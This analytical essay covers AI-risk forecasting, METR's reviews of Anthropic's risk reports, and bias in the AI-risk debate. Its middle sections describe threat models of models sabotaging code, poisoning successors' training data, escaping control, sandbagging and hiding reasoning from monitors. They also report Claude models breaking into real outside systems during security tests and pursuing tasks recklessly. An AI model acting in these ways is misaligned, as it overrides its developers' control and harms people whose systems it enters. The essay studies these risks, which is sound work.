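Three months later, Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters again about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. By then the forecasters knew the result of the trial. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change may be sensible, because the risk of an outbreak depends on much more than what novices can do in eight weeks.

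The trial showed that a model's score on a written test can be a misleading guide to how much it helps beginners. One of the trial's organisers writes in an article published by METR (2026) that, in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the report on the trial, found no substantial gain in finishing the work and only a modest benefit on some intermediate steps. A forecaster who assumed that a model with excellent test answers would make beginners successful would have overestimated the benefit.

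Forecasters may now be making the opposite mistake, underestimating how much AI helps novices because the trial tested models that are already obsolete. After seeing the trial's result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated it in 2026, and 11% in 2030. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models had made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

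### Judging research ideas

Safety researchers usually can't tell quickly which ideas are good, but they still have to choose between proposals. One way to study those choices is to check whether experts agree on them. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models would pick the same proposal as experts in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. They estimated that people would match the experts' choices 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested matched them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

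How good 77% is depends on what lies behind the agreement. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two judges independently pick it with probability *q*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.77,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.87. On those assumptions, each judge would be right about seven times in eight. But experts who trained in the same field may all favour a fashionable method that doesn't work. To find out, someone would have to carry out both proposals in many pairs and compare the results.

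A researcher may judge strangers' proposals fairly and still overrate a project they have spent a year on. To test for a blind spot, each researcher could rank a set of proposals that included their own, then estimate how much they had favoured their own proposal and how much their colleagues had favoured theirs. Comparing the rankings with those of outside judges would show whether the estimates were right.

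*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another study from August 2026, did measure whether ideas worked. AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks. The best automated methods outperformed theirs, and the agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas.

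This is evidence that the researchers' first ideas were less useful than one might have hoped, but the comparison was uneven because each human method was a single attempt, while the agents were represented by their best method. Experienced researchers normally run an experiment, see what fails and try again. The comparison also measures how good the researchers' ideas were, not how well they judged them. A researcher who correctly expected their own method to fail would have shown sound judgement. Asking each researcher to predict their method's score, with a range, would have tested for both error and overprecision.

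*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* covers failures that existing benchmarks can already detect. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research also includes important tasks without such a check, where people and AI agents may overlook the same errors and wrongly conclude that a system is safe. It does not measure how often this happens. The developers in METR's study believed they had saved time until a comparison of the hours showed they hadn't, and a researcher deciding whether a new AI system is safe may have no comparable measurement to check against.

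## How far can AI companies' assessments of their own risks be relied on?

The company that builds an AI system usually decides whether it is safe enough to use. Some companies explain these decisions in risk reports, where they set out their arguments about how dangerous their models are. Anthropic's reports have had the closest outside review. One reviewer, METR, agreed with Anthropic's main verdicts, but during 2026 it became more critical of the arguments behind them. The verdicts seem to be reasonably accurate about how dangerous the models were at the time, but weak evidence of whether Anthropic would notice if a later model were much more dangerous.

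### From evidence to a verdict

Anthropic tried out the format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

The report covered nine ways this could happen, including that a model might hide flaws in the company's code, corrupt its successors' training data or escape the company's control. For each one, Anthropic listed the obstacles and estimated how strong they were. It also argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

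Tests supplied some of the evidence, but people had to judge what the results meant, and they disagreed on at least one question that no test result could settle. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 had little to gain from pretending to be less capable, because the company would then use it less and give it fewer chances to do harm. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) countered that a model might hide its abilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

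METR still thought the evidence was strong enough to support the verdict. An earlier draft of its review raised six significant issues, and the final version raised three, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 might reason about misaligned goals without showing it in its written reasoning. METR considered this unlikely, and became only slightly less confident in the verdict. It also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence would have changed the conclusion if the results had been different.

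Verbal labels for risk are also ambiguous. METR agreed in one place that the risk of sabotage was "low" and in another that it was "very low", apparently meaning the same thing. Either phrase could mean a 1% chance of catastrophe to one person and a 0.01% chance to another. Nobody can check the calibration of such verdicts unless the labels are tied to stated probabilities.

By August 2026 the argument had become more elaborate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based its verdict on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend, on eight claims. One was that severe misalignment was very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic supported this claim with four arguments. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the new ones each led it to consider such misalignment unlikely. Its experiments with deliberately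 adversarial training and its examination of how it had trained the new models each led it to consider such misalignment "somewhat unlikely".

Four moderately reassuring arguments may together justify "very unlikely", depending on whether they could all fail at once. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and each argument is three times as likely to look convincing if the model is safe. If the arguments are independent, all four together are 81 times (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) as likely to look convincing if the model is safe, and the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.3%. But all four might depend on one assumption, such as that tests would expose a misaligned model. In the extreme case, they would count as only one argument, and the chance would fall only to about 8%.

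Anthropic listed reasons why its assumptions might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It raised its overall assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Two careful teams could easily choose different labels based on the same evidence.

### METR's criticisms

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development (R&D) in any field was very low, based partly on a survey of staff who used Claude Opus 4.6. In a review published in May, METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research, including its trial of AI coding tools, had also shown how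 hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. More seriously, Anthropic had not considered that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the verdict if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

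Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its argument could have led to the same conclusion about a more dangerous model. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report and wrote a second review to cover the changes. Even so, in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion.

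In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August verdict on misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

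A reassuring result means little if the same methods would also have given it for a dangerous model. And if a model is judged safe mainly because its abilities are limited, that verdict could become outdated with the next, more capable model. Jurkovic and colleagues had less evidence than later reviewers, because they read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version still included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that monitoring at Anthropic was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it did neither.

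### Is AI doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress?

METR published two more documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold requires Anthropic's overall progress to be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase. Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it in the months before the August report, and decides when its models have met it.

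Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR saw a less definite private version of the report. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

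The two versions are consistent, because Anthropic's private central estimate was also below two. But someone who read only the public version would have thought that the threshold was further away than Anthropic privately believed, and that the company was more certain of this than it was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

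To make its own estimate, METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. The table uses numbers reported by Brinsa to show how much the figure depends on what is measured.

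| Measure | Factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 would not have surprised it |
| Combined benchmark scores, main analysis | About 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores, other assumptions about task difficulty | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Staff poll on the speed of their own work | About 12 | |

The range for the main analysis covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Most of the other assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Progress at Anthropic was also fairly slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. This matters for the threshold because Anthropic has to compare its present pace with its fastest earlier one. If that fastest pace was 20% above METR's starting point, a doubling by METR's measure would be only about a 1.67-fold increase by Anthropic's.

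METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the increase. It estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, but called this figure subjective. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

A poll answer of 12 can be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace of progress. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. Suppose each contributed half of past progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Finding better methods takes both people's work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work increases, people must do 3² = 9 times as much of it to triple the pace at which methods improve. Cotra uses this kind of calculation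 to estimate that doubling the overall pace takes about 4 to 9 times as much work, rising to perhaps 10 as good ideas become harder to find.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks this matches the poll surprisingly well. But the assumptions are loose enough to fit many answers. The staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the poll as very loose evidence.

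In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the assessment. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR had found the redactions for the 2025 pilot small and reasonable, but this time it said readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

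Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rival laboratories how to go faster. Even people who worry about AI have some reason to want such details withheld from rivals, since publishing a method for speeding up research could increase the danger METR was trying to assess.

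By then Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. METR itself said only that a crossing was plausible for July, and the published evidence supports no stronger claim because the starting point is uncertain.

### What other companies publish

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also assess their own models, but in the examples below they report abilities more than they argue for an overall level of risk. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's document for Gemini 4 Argon lists two levels of ability in machine-learning R&D, one for automating it and one for accelerating it, as not reached. Such a verdict can be easier to check than "low risk" because it refers to a defined ability, but it doesn't cover how likely the model is to misuse its abilities or how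 well the company could stop it. When Google DeepMind both defines the level and runs the tests, it has much the same discretion as Anthropic.

METR has tested several OpenAI models before release, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the tests could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence in its results. That confidence depended partly on OpenAI answering accurately, but a false answer to a direct question is more serious than an omission, so a company has more to lose by giving one.

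Testing a single model can miss dangers that come from how a company uses it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* therefore covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report was a pilot exercise on the risk of rogue deployments, in which agents operate without the company's permission. METR said the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

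Anthropic's faults are better known than its competitors' partly because METR has reviewed its reports so often. A company that publishes a one-line verdict gives critics less to criticize. Ranking companies by how many errors outsiders have found would be a mistake, because it would reward those that reveal the least.

### The case for inside knowledge

Company staff use models months before the public does, and they see failed experiments, training data and unpublished results. In 2026 this access seems to have helped them judge the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the unreleased models made that much harder to argue.

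Some well-informed outsiders had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR published its figure of about two. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had also questioned an earlier Anthropic figure because it seemed too high, arguing that AI was very unlikely to be having the same effect as making staff four times as fast at everything they did.

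Insiders seem to have been closer to the truth, though METR's estimate is not an independent measure of it, because METR used Anthropic's data and any error in those data could affect both estimates. METR also saw the evidence later, when there was more of it. Still, anyone who dismissed a company's assessment merely because it came from the company would have done badly on this question.

However, staff can miss a problem even when they have access to the relevant information. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of its models' activity. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of relevant records that contained a fourth incident. Staff came across those records in August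 while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

The August risk report disclosed another oversight. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that one of Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. In both cases the company had the records it needed. It found the missed incident partly because someone else was about to look at those records.

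Anthropic's leaders also defend its assessments by pointing to its conduct. In October, chief executive Dario Amodei replied to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who had listed actions that seemed at odds with the company's stated concern for safety. In the reply, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei said these actions were far outweighed by the company's costly choices in favour of safety over the past year, such as its support for a California AI law and its strict biological safeguards. Such choices are good evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but people who sincerely care about safety can still misjudge a risk.

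One item on Calvin's list was a letter to Congress that Anthropic later walked back. In it, the company had said that the security incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The test was misconfigured, because it connected the models to the internet by mistake. But in its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Blaming circumstances for a failure is a familiar self-serving bias, though the letter may also have reflected legal caution or haste. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better.

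### The *Challenger* estimates

People inside an organization can disagree widely about its risks, so a company's stated view may not reflect what all its insiders believe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, collected estimates of the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that they ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the very low ones.

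*Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of losing a shuttle in 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000 by the managers' figure and about 22% by the engineers'. The whole programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Feynman spoke to people after the accident, when hindsight could have made the engineers more pessimistic, but the later record supports their estimate.

Before the accident, the shuttle's 24 safe flights had looked reassuring, but there was a 79% chance of such a record even if the engineers' estimate of the risk was right. Hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets on some of those flights, and officials came to accept the damage because the shuttles had survived it. The night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and NASA's most senior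 launch officials did not hear of the objection before liftoff.

AI companies risk making the same mistake with their own record. One of Anthropic's arguments in August was that its experience with earlier models made hidden, pervasive misalignment unlikely in the new ones. That is reasonable if the new models resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. But if earlier models were safe mostly because they weren't capable enough to do great harm, their record gives little reassurance about much more capable successors. The absence of a catastrophe so far also can't confirm that the risk is "very low". If each of five models had carried a 1% risk, there would still have been about a 95% chance that nothing went wrong.

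The shuttle engineers could also consult the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 previous flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes, so an AI engineer's estimate may deserve less trust than a shuttle engineer's did.

Nobody has published separate risk estimates from managers and engineers at AI companies, so we don't know whether a similar gap exists there. Anthropic has allowed some dissent to reach the public. It published a separate internal team's review of the 2025 pilot alongside METR's. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Asking managers and engineers for separate numerical estimates would reveal more than either step, because an employee's estimate can differ from a manager's by a factor of a thousand without the employee feeling like a whistleblower.

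### Explaining a reassuring verdict

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They might have wanted to assure the government that the shuttle was safe to keep its funding, or they might have believed the figure because they had lost touch with their engineers. An AI company's risk assessment could be too reassuring for either reason, or because the company lacked the evidence to judge the risk accurately.

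Whoever wrote the private version in August knew that the speed-up might exceed two, so the gap between the private and public wording looks like a choice about what to tell the public rather than a blind spot. Incentives may explain this choice, since crossing the threshold would have brought unwelcome attention. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that a company's progress is accelerating. Anthropic may also have cut a qualification simply to keep the text short.

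Anthropic has not consistently played down or exaggerated its progress. Its *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was producing eight times as much code as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In September, while METR was still collecting its data, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

Secrecy is a separate problem, because redactions stop readers from checking a conclusion but don't make it wrong. In November, researchers at METR and Anthropic were still substantially uncertain after seeing the redacted evidence. Publishing that evidence would have let more people look for mistakes, but it would not have settled how fast AI was speeding up research.

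Thin evidence probably explains much of the uncertainty in the August report. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy to show differences between its newest models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses a section of the August report on training that exposed models' written reasoning to grading. Such training can make the reasoning less useful for finding out what models intend, because they may learn to write reasoning that looks good to graders. Even an unbiased evaluator would face these difficulties.

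To find a blind spot, researchers would need to compare how a company judges itself with how it judges others. In one possible test, which nobody seems to have tried, a company's risk team would assess anonymous evidence about several models, some its own and some a rival's, and a second team would assess the same evidence with the names attached. If the second team rated the company's own models as safer than the first team did, and the rival's as more dangerous, that would show a double standard. If the second team also denied that the names had influenced them, that would be evidence of a blind spot.

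METR's judgement needs the same scrutiny. Its researchers disagreed about the speed-up and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a large one. Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, but that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. It therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies and some reason to show that AI risk deserves attention. These incentives don't show whether its estimate is too high or too low.

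Three of Anthropic's known errors made its models look safer or slower to advance than they were. The company counted a missing survey answer as a no, missed a fourth security incident and told the public less than it knew about the speed-up. These errors can't show whether Anthropic's assessments lean towards reassurance in general. Even if its errors were random, most of the known ones might be reassuring, because reviewers of a safety argument look mainly for unjustified reassurance and mistakes that make a model seem too dangerous rarely make the news.

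## When each side calls the other biased, how far should anyone discount their own view?

Nearly everyone in the dispute over AI risk has some motive that could distort their judgement, so pointing out one side's motives does little to show which side is right. A justified charge of bias is a reason to give someone's opinion less weight, but it can't show that the opinion is false. People who accept such a charge against themselves have to decide how far to change their view, and in which direction. A simple formula can calculate this, but only with a record of past forecasts, which nobody has for long-range AI risk.

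### The charges and the replies

Some of the bluntest accusations come from an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote the participants under invented names.

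A sceptic called Blake complained that the worried side spends "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". The strongest version of this charge is that AI safety attracts people who are already alarmed, then gives them jobs, grants and like-minded friends. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gives this some support. A comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

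Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. These results fit the suggestion, but a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable would also explain the extreme long-range forecasts.

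Safety researchers can reply that their concern came first and led them into the field. Selection also affected who joined the tournament. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director recalls that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away to spend the 50 hours reducing the risks instead. If so, the tournament understated the gap between the two groups.

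Critics say that money and status give AI company staff reasons to believe that building powerful AI is wise. Riley, one of the worried participants, wrote that strong economic, political and academic incentives favour pressing ahead whether or not anyone has solved the safety problems. Critics can also point to the companies' actions. Nathan Calvin's list for Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and the end of the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control.

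Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively if it is one of the leading developers. On that view, buying computing power also serves safety. The argument may be right, but it would appeal both to someone who wanted commercial success and to someone who cared only about safety, so accepting it is weak evidence of a person's motives. Amodei also pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the company's costly safety decisions. He is right, so a possible motive proves little on its own.

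Sceptics are accused of defending positions they took in public. Someone who has told readers for years that AI is overhyped would lose face by changing their mind. When their predictions failed, the experts Tetlock studied changed their minds less than they had said they would. Gary Marcus called one forecast "pure fantasy", which would be awkward to take back, though that doesn't show he would refuse to. Prominent people who worry about AI have also taken public positions.

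Many sceptics say they distrust long chains of theory. Gus, another participant, objected to "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence". The sceptics also said they would raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1% if an organisation such as METR found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Naming such a test in advance is a good answer to the charge of stubbornness, provided they do raise their estimates if such evidence appears.

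### Does discussion close the gap?

If each side's bias came mainly from not having heard the other's arguments, long discussions should bring their estimates closer together. The institute tried this twice. In the 2022 tournament, participants debated online for four months, with cash prizes for explanations that their teammates found useful. The 2023 collaboration lasted eight weeks. The table shows each group's estimate of the chance of disaster from AI by 2100.

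| Group | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | Human extinction | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | Human extinction | 6% | 3% |
| Collaboration sceptics | Existential catastrophe | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Collaboration worried group | Existential catastrophe | 25% | 20% |

An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The figures for the collaboration are medians.

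The AI experts in the tournament seem to have lowered their estimate considerably. The gap between them and the superforecasters fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high, down from 12 times at the start. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash" overall, and that news about AI safety during the tournament might explain the experts' change. Dropouts may also have lowered the experts' estimate. According to another comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the group's estimate would have fallen even if nobody changed their mind.

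Several participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and had forgotten their own reasoning by then. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Some arguments also made no progress. Karger describes experts who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

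The adversarial collaboration avoided some of these problems. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, both sides could describe their opponents' arguments well, and Blake could imitate the worried side's irritation at the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

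The worried participants and the sceptics still disagreed almost as much as before. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the new attention AI was getting from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. One of the other three cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, which the discussions may have prompted. The sceptics' estimates showed no clear trend, since their median rose slightly while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

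The organisers had chosen these people because they disagreed strongly, so a less committed group might have moved further. Still, small changes are common when researchers work with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects and found that about 34% described some change in belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

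Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find the dangerous abilities that the sceptics named. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

A sceptic who expects to remain a sceptic is not necessarily being stubborn, because arithmetic partly explains the expectation. A consistent forecaster's present estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who now says 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance that their estimate will be 1% or more in 2030, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

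The two sides agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause a very bad outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within a thousand years. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Much of the apparent complacency on one side and alarmism on the other is a disagreement about timing.

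For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people trust their peers to notice important new evidence. That trust is sensible, but if everyone waits for people who already share their outlook to change their minds first, both groups will be slow to revise their views.

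### What a biased source shows

When informed people disagree with us, we often blame bias and give their opinion less weight. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, calls this debunking and asks when it is reasonable. In one example, borrowed from the philosopher David Christensen, you are at a school music contest and think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father.

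The father's bias means he would probably have praised Aksel either way, but it doesn't show that Aksel played worse. Suppose he would prefer Aksel's performance 95% of the time when Aksel was better and 90% of the time when Kirsten was. If you had no opinion of your own, his verdict for Aksel would raise the chance that Aksel was better from 50% to only about 51%. The same verdict from a neutral listener who is right 80% of the time would raise it to 80%. Discovering the father's bias therefore leaves you with roughly the view you had before he spoke.

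Unlike his opinion, his arguments can be checked. If he says Kirsten missed a difficult passage, you can listen to a recording. Similarly, anyone can test an AI company's claim about a benchmark score, whatever the company's motives. Bias matters more when a conclusion rests on someone's overall judgement of many vague considerations, as most long-range estimates of AI risk do.

Even a well-known source of bias doesn't always justify dismissing someone's judgment. Ballantyne points out that a father judging his son's contest might be a professional judge who has learned to avoid favouritism. People who dismiss an opponent as biased should look for anything that might counteract the bias, but they seldom do. They should also check whether the same bias affects them.

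Two common ways of debunking opponents are much weaker. The first is to reason that you are right, so your opponent is wrong, and since they are clever and well informed, they must be biased. That argument would let anyone dismiss any critic, however expert. The second is to reason that one side must be biased and that it isn't you. Research on the bias blind spot has found that most people feel unbiased whether they are or not, which weakens your claim to be unbiased. It is also possible that neither side is biased, because people who start from different premises can reach different conclusions. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, traces the opposing views to different definitions, facts, causal claims and moral assumptions.

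The philosopher Thomas Kelly offers a reason, besides vanity and the naive realism described earlier, why bias is easier to see in people who disagree with us. Roughly, bias means departing from the correct answer in a consistent direction, and people have to rely on their own judgment of what is correct. Suppose one researcher thinks the risk from AI is about 10%, while a colleague keeps giving figures near 0.1%. The researcher will see the colleague's estimates as consistently too low, as they would be if the colleague were biased, and the colleague will see the researcher's as consistently too high. Because each impression of bias follows from the person's own estimate, it adds no new evidence about who is right.

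Ballantyne concludes that people can debunk their opponents less often than they would like, and should therefore hold many controversial views less confidently. The philosopher Adam Elga uses an analogy to show why feeling clear-headed is not enough. A pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet calculates how much fuel is left, knowing that a lack of oxygen at that height often impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. Repeating the calculation won't help much, because the pilot would be using the same impaired brain, but an oxygen detector would help.

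The physiologist J. S. Haldane wrote of his time in a low-pressure chamber that he had "always been quite confident" in his own sanity and realised only afterwards that he could not have been sane at the time.

Elga has also argued that once people learn how common it is to overrate oneself, they should lower their opinion of their own abilities. If they don't, they keep a belief that they themselves think the evidence doesn't support. The pilot analogy is less helpful for deciding how large the correction should be, because researchers can measure how much thin air impairs people's arithmetic, but the blind spot questionnaire doesn't measure how accurate anyone's forecasts are.

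### Treating oneself as an instrument

One way to decide how far to discount your own view is to treat your judgement like a measuring instrument. If a thermometer has a known rate of error, you trust its readings only as much as that rate warrants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes this as matching your confidence to your expected reliability.

White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, considers what follows if we treat ourselves as we already treat other people, as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. It seems that we then can't trust our own convictions over someone else's unless we already had reason to think we were more likely to be right.

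Suppose you and a colleague each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, make your errors independently, and now disagree. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, your answer favours yes by 4 to 1 and your colleague's favours no by 4 to 1. These cancel out, so you should both say 50%. If your colleague is right only 70% of the time, the odds are 4 ÷ (7/3), or about 1.7 to 1, in your favour. You may still prefer your own answer, but your confidence in it should fall from 80% to about 63%.

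White suggests that our position may not be as bad as it first appears. One objection to treating oneself like a thermometer, judged only by its record, is that a person also has reasons for their view. Someone who has found a specific mistake in an opponent's calculation shouldn't ignore it just because the two of them have equally good records.

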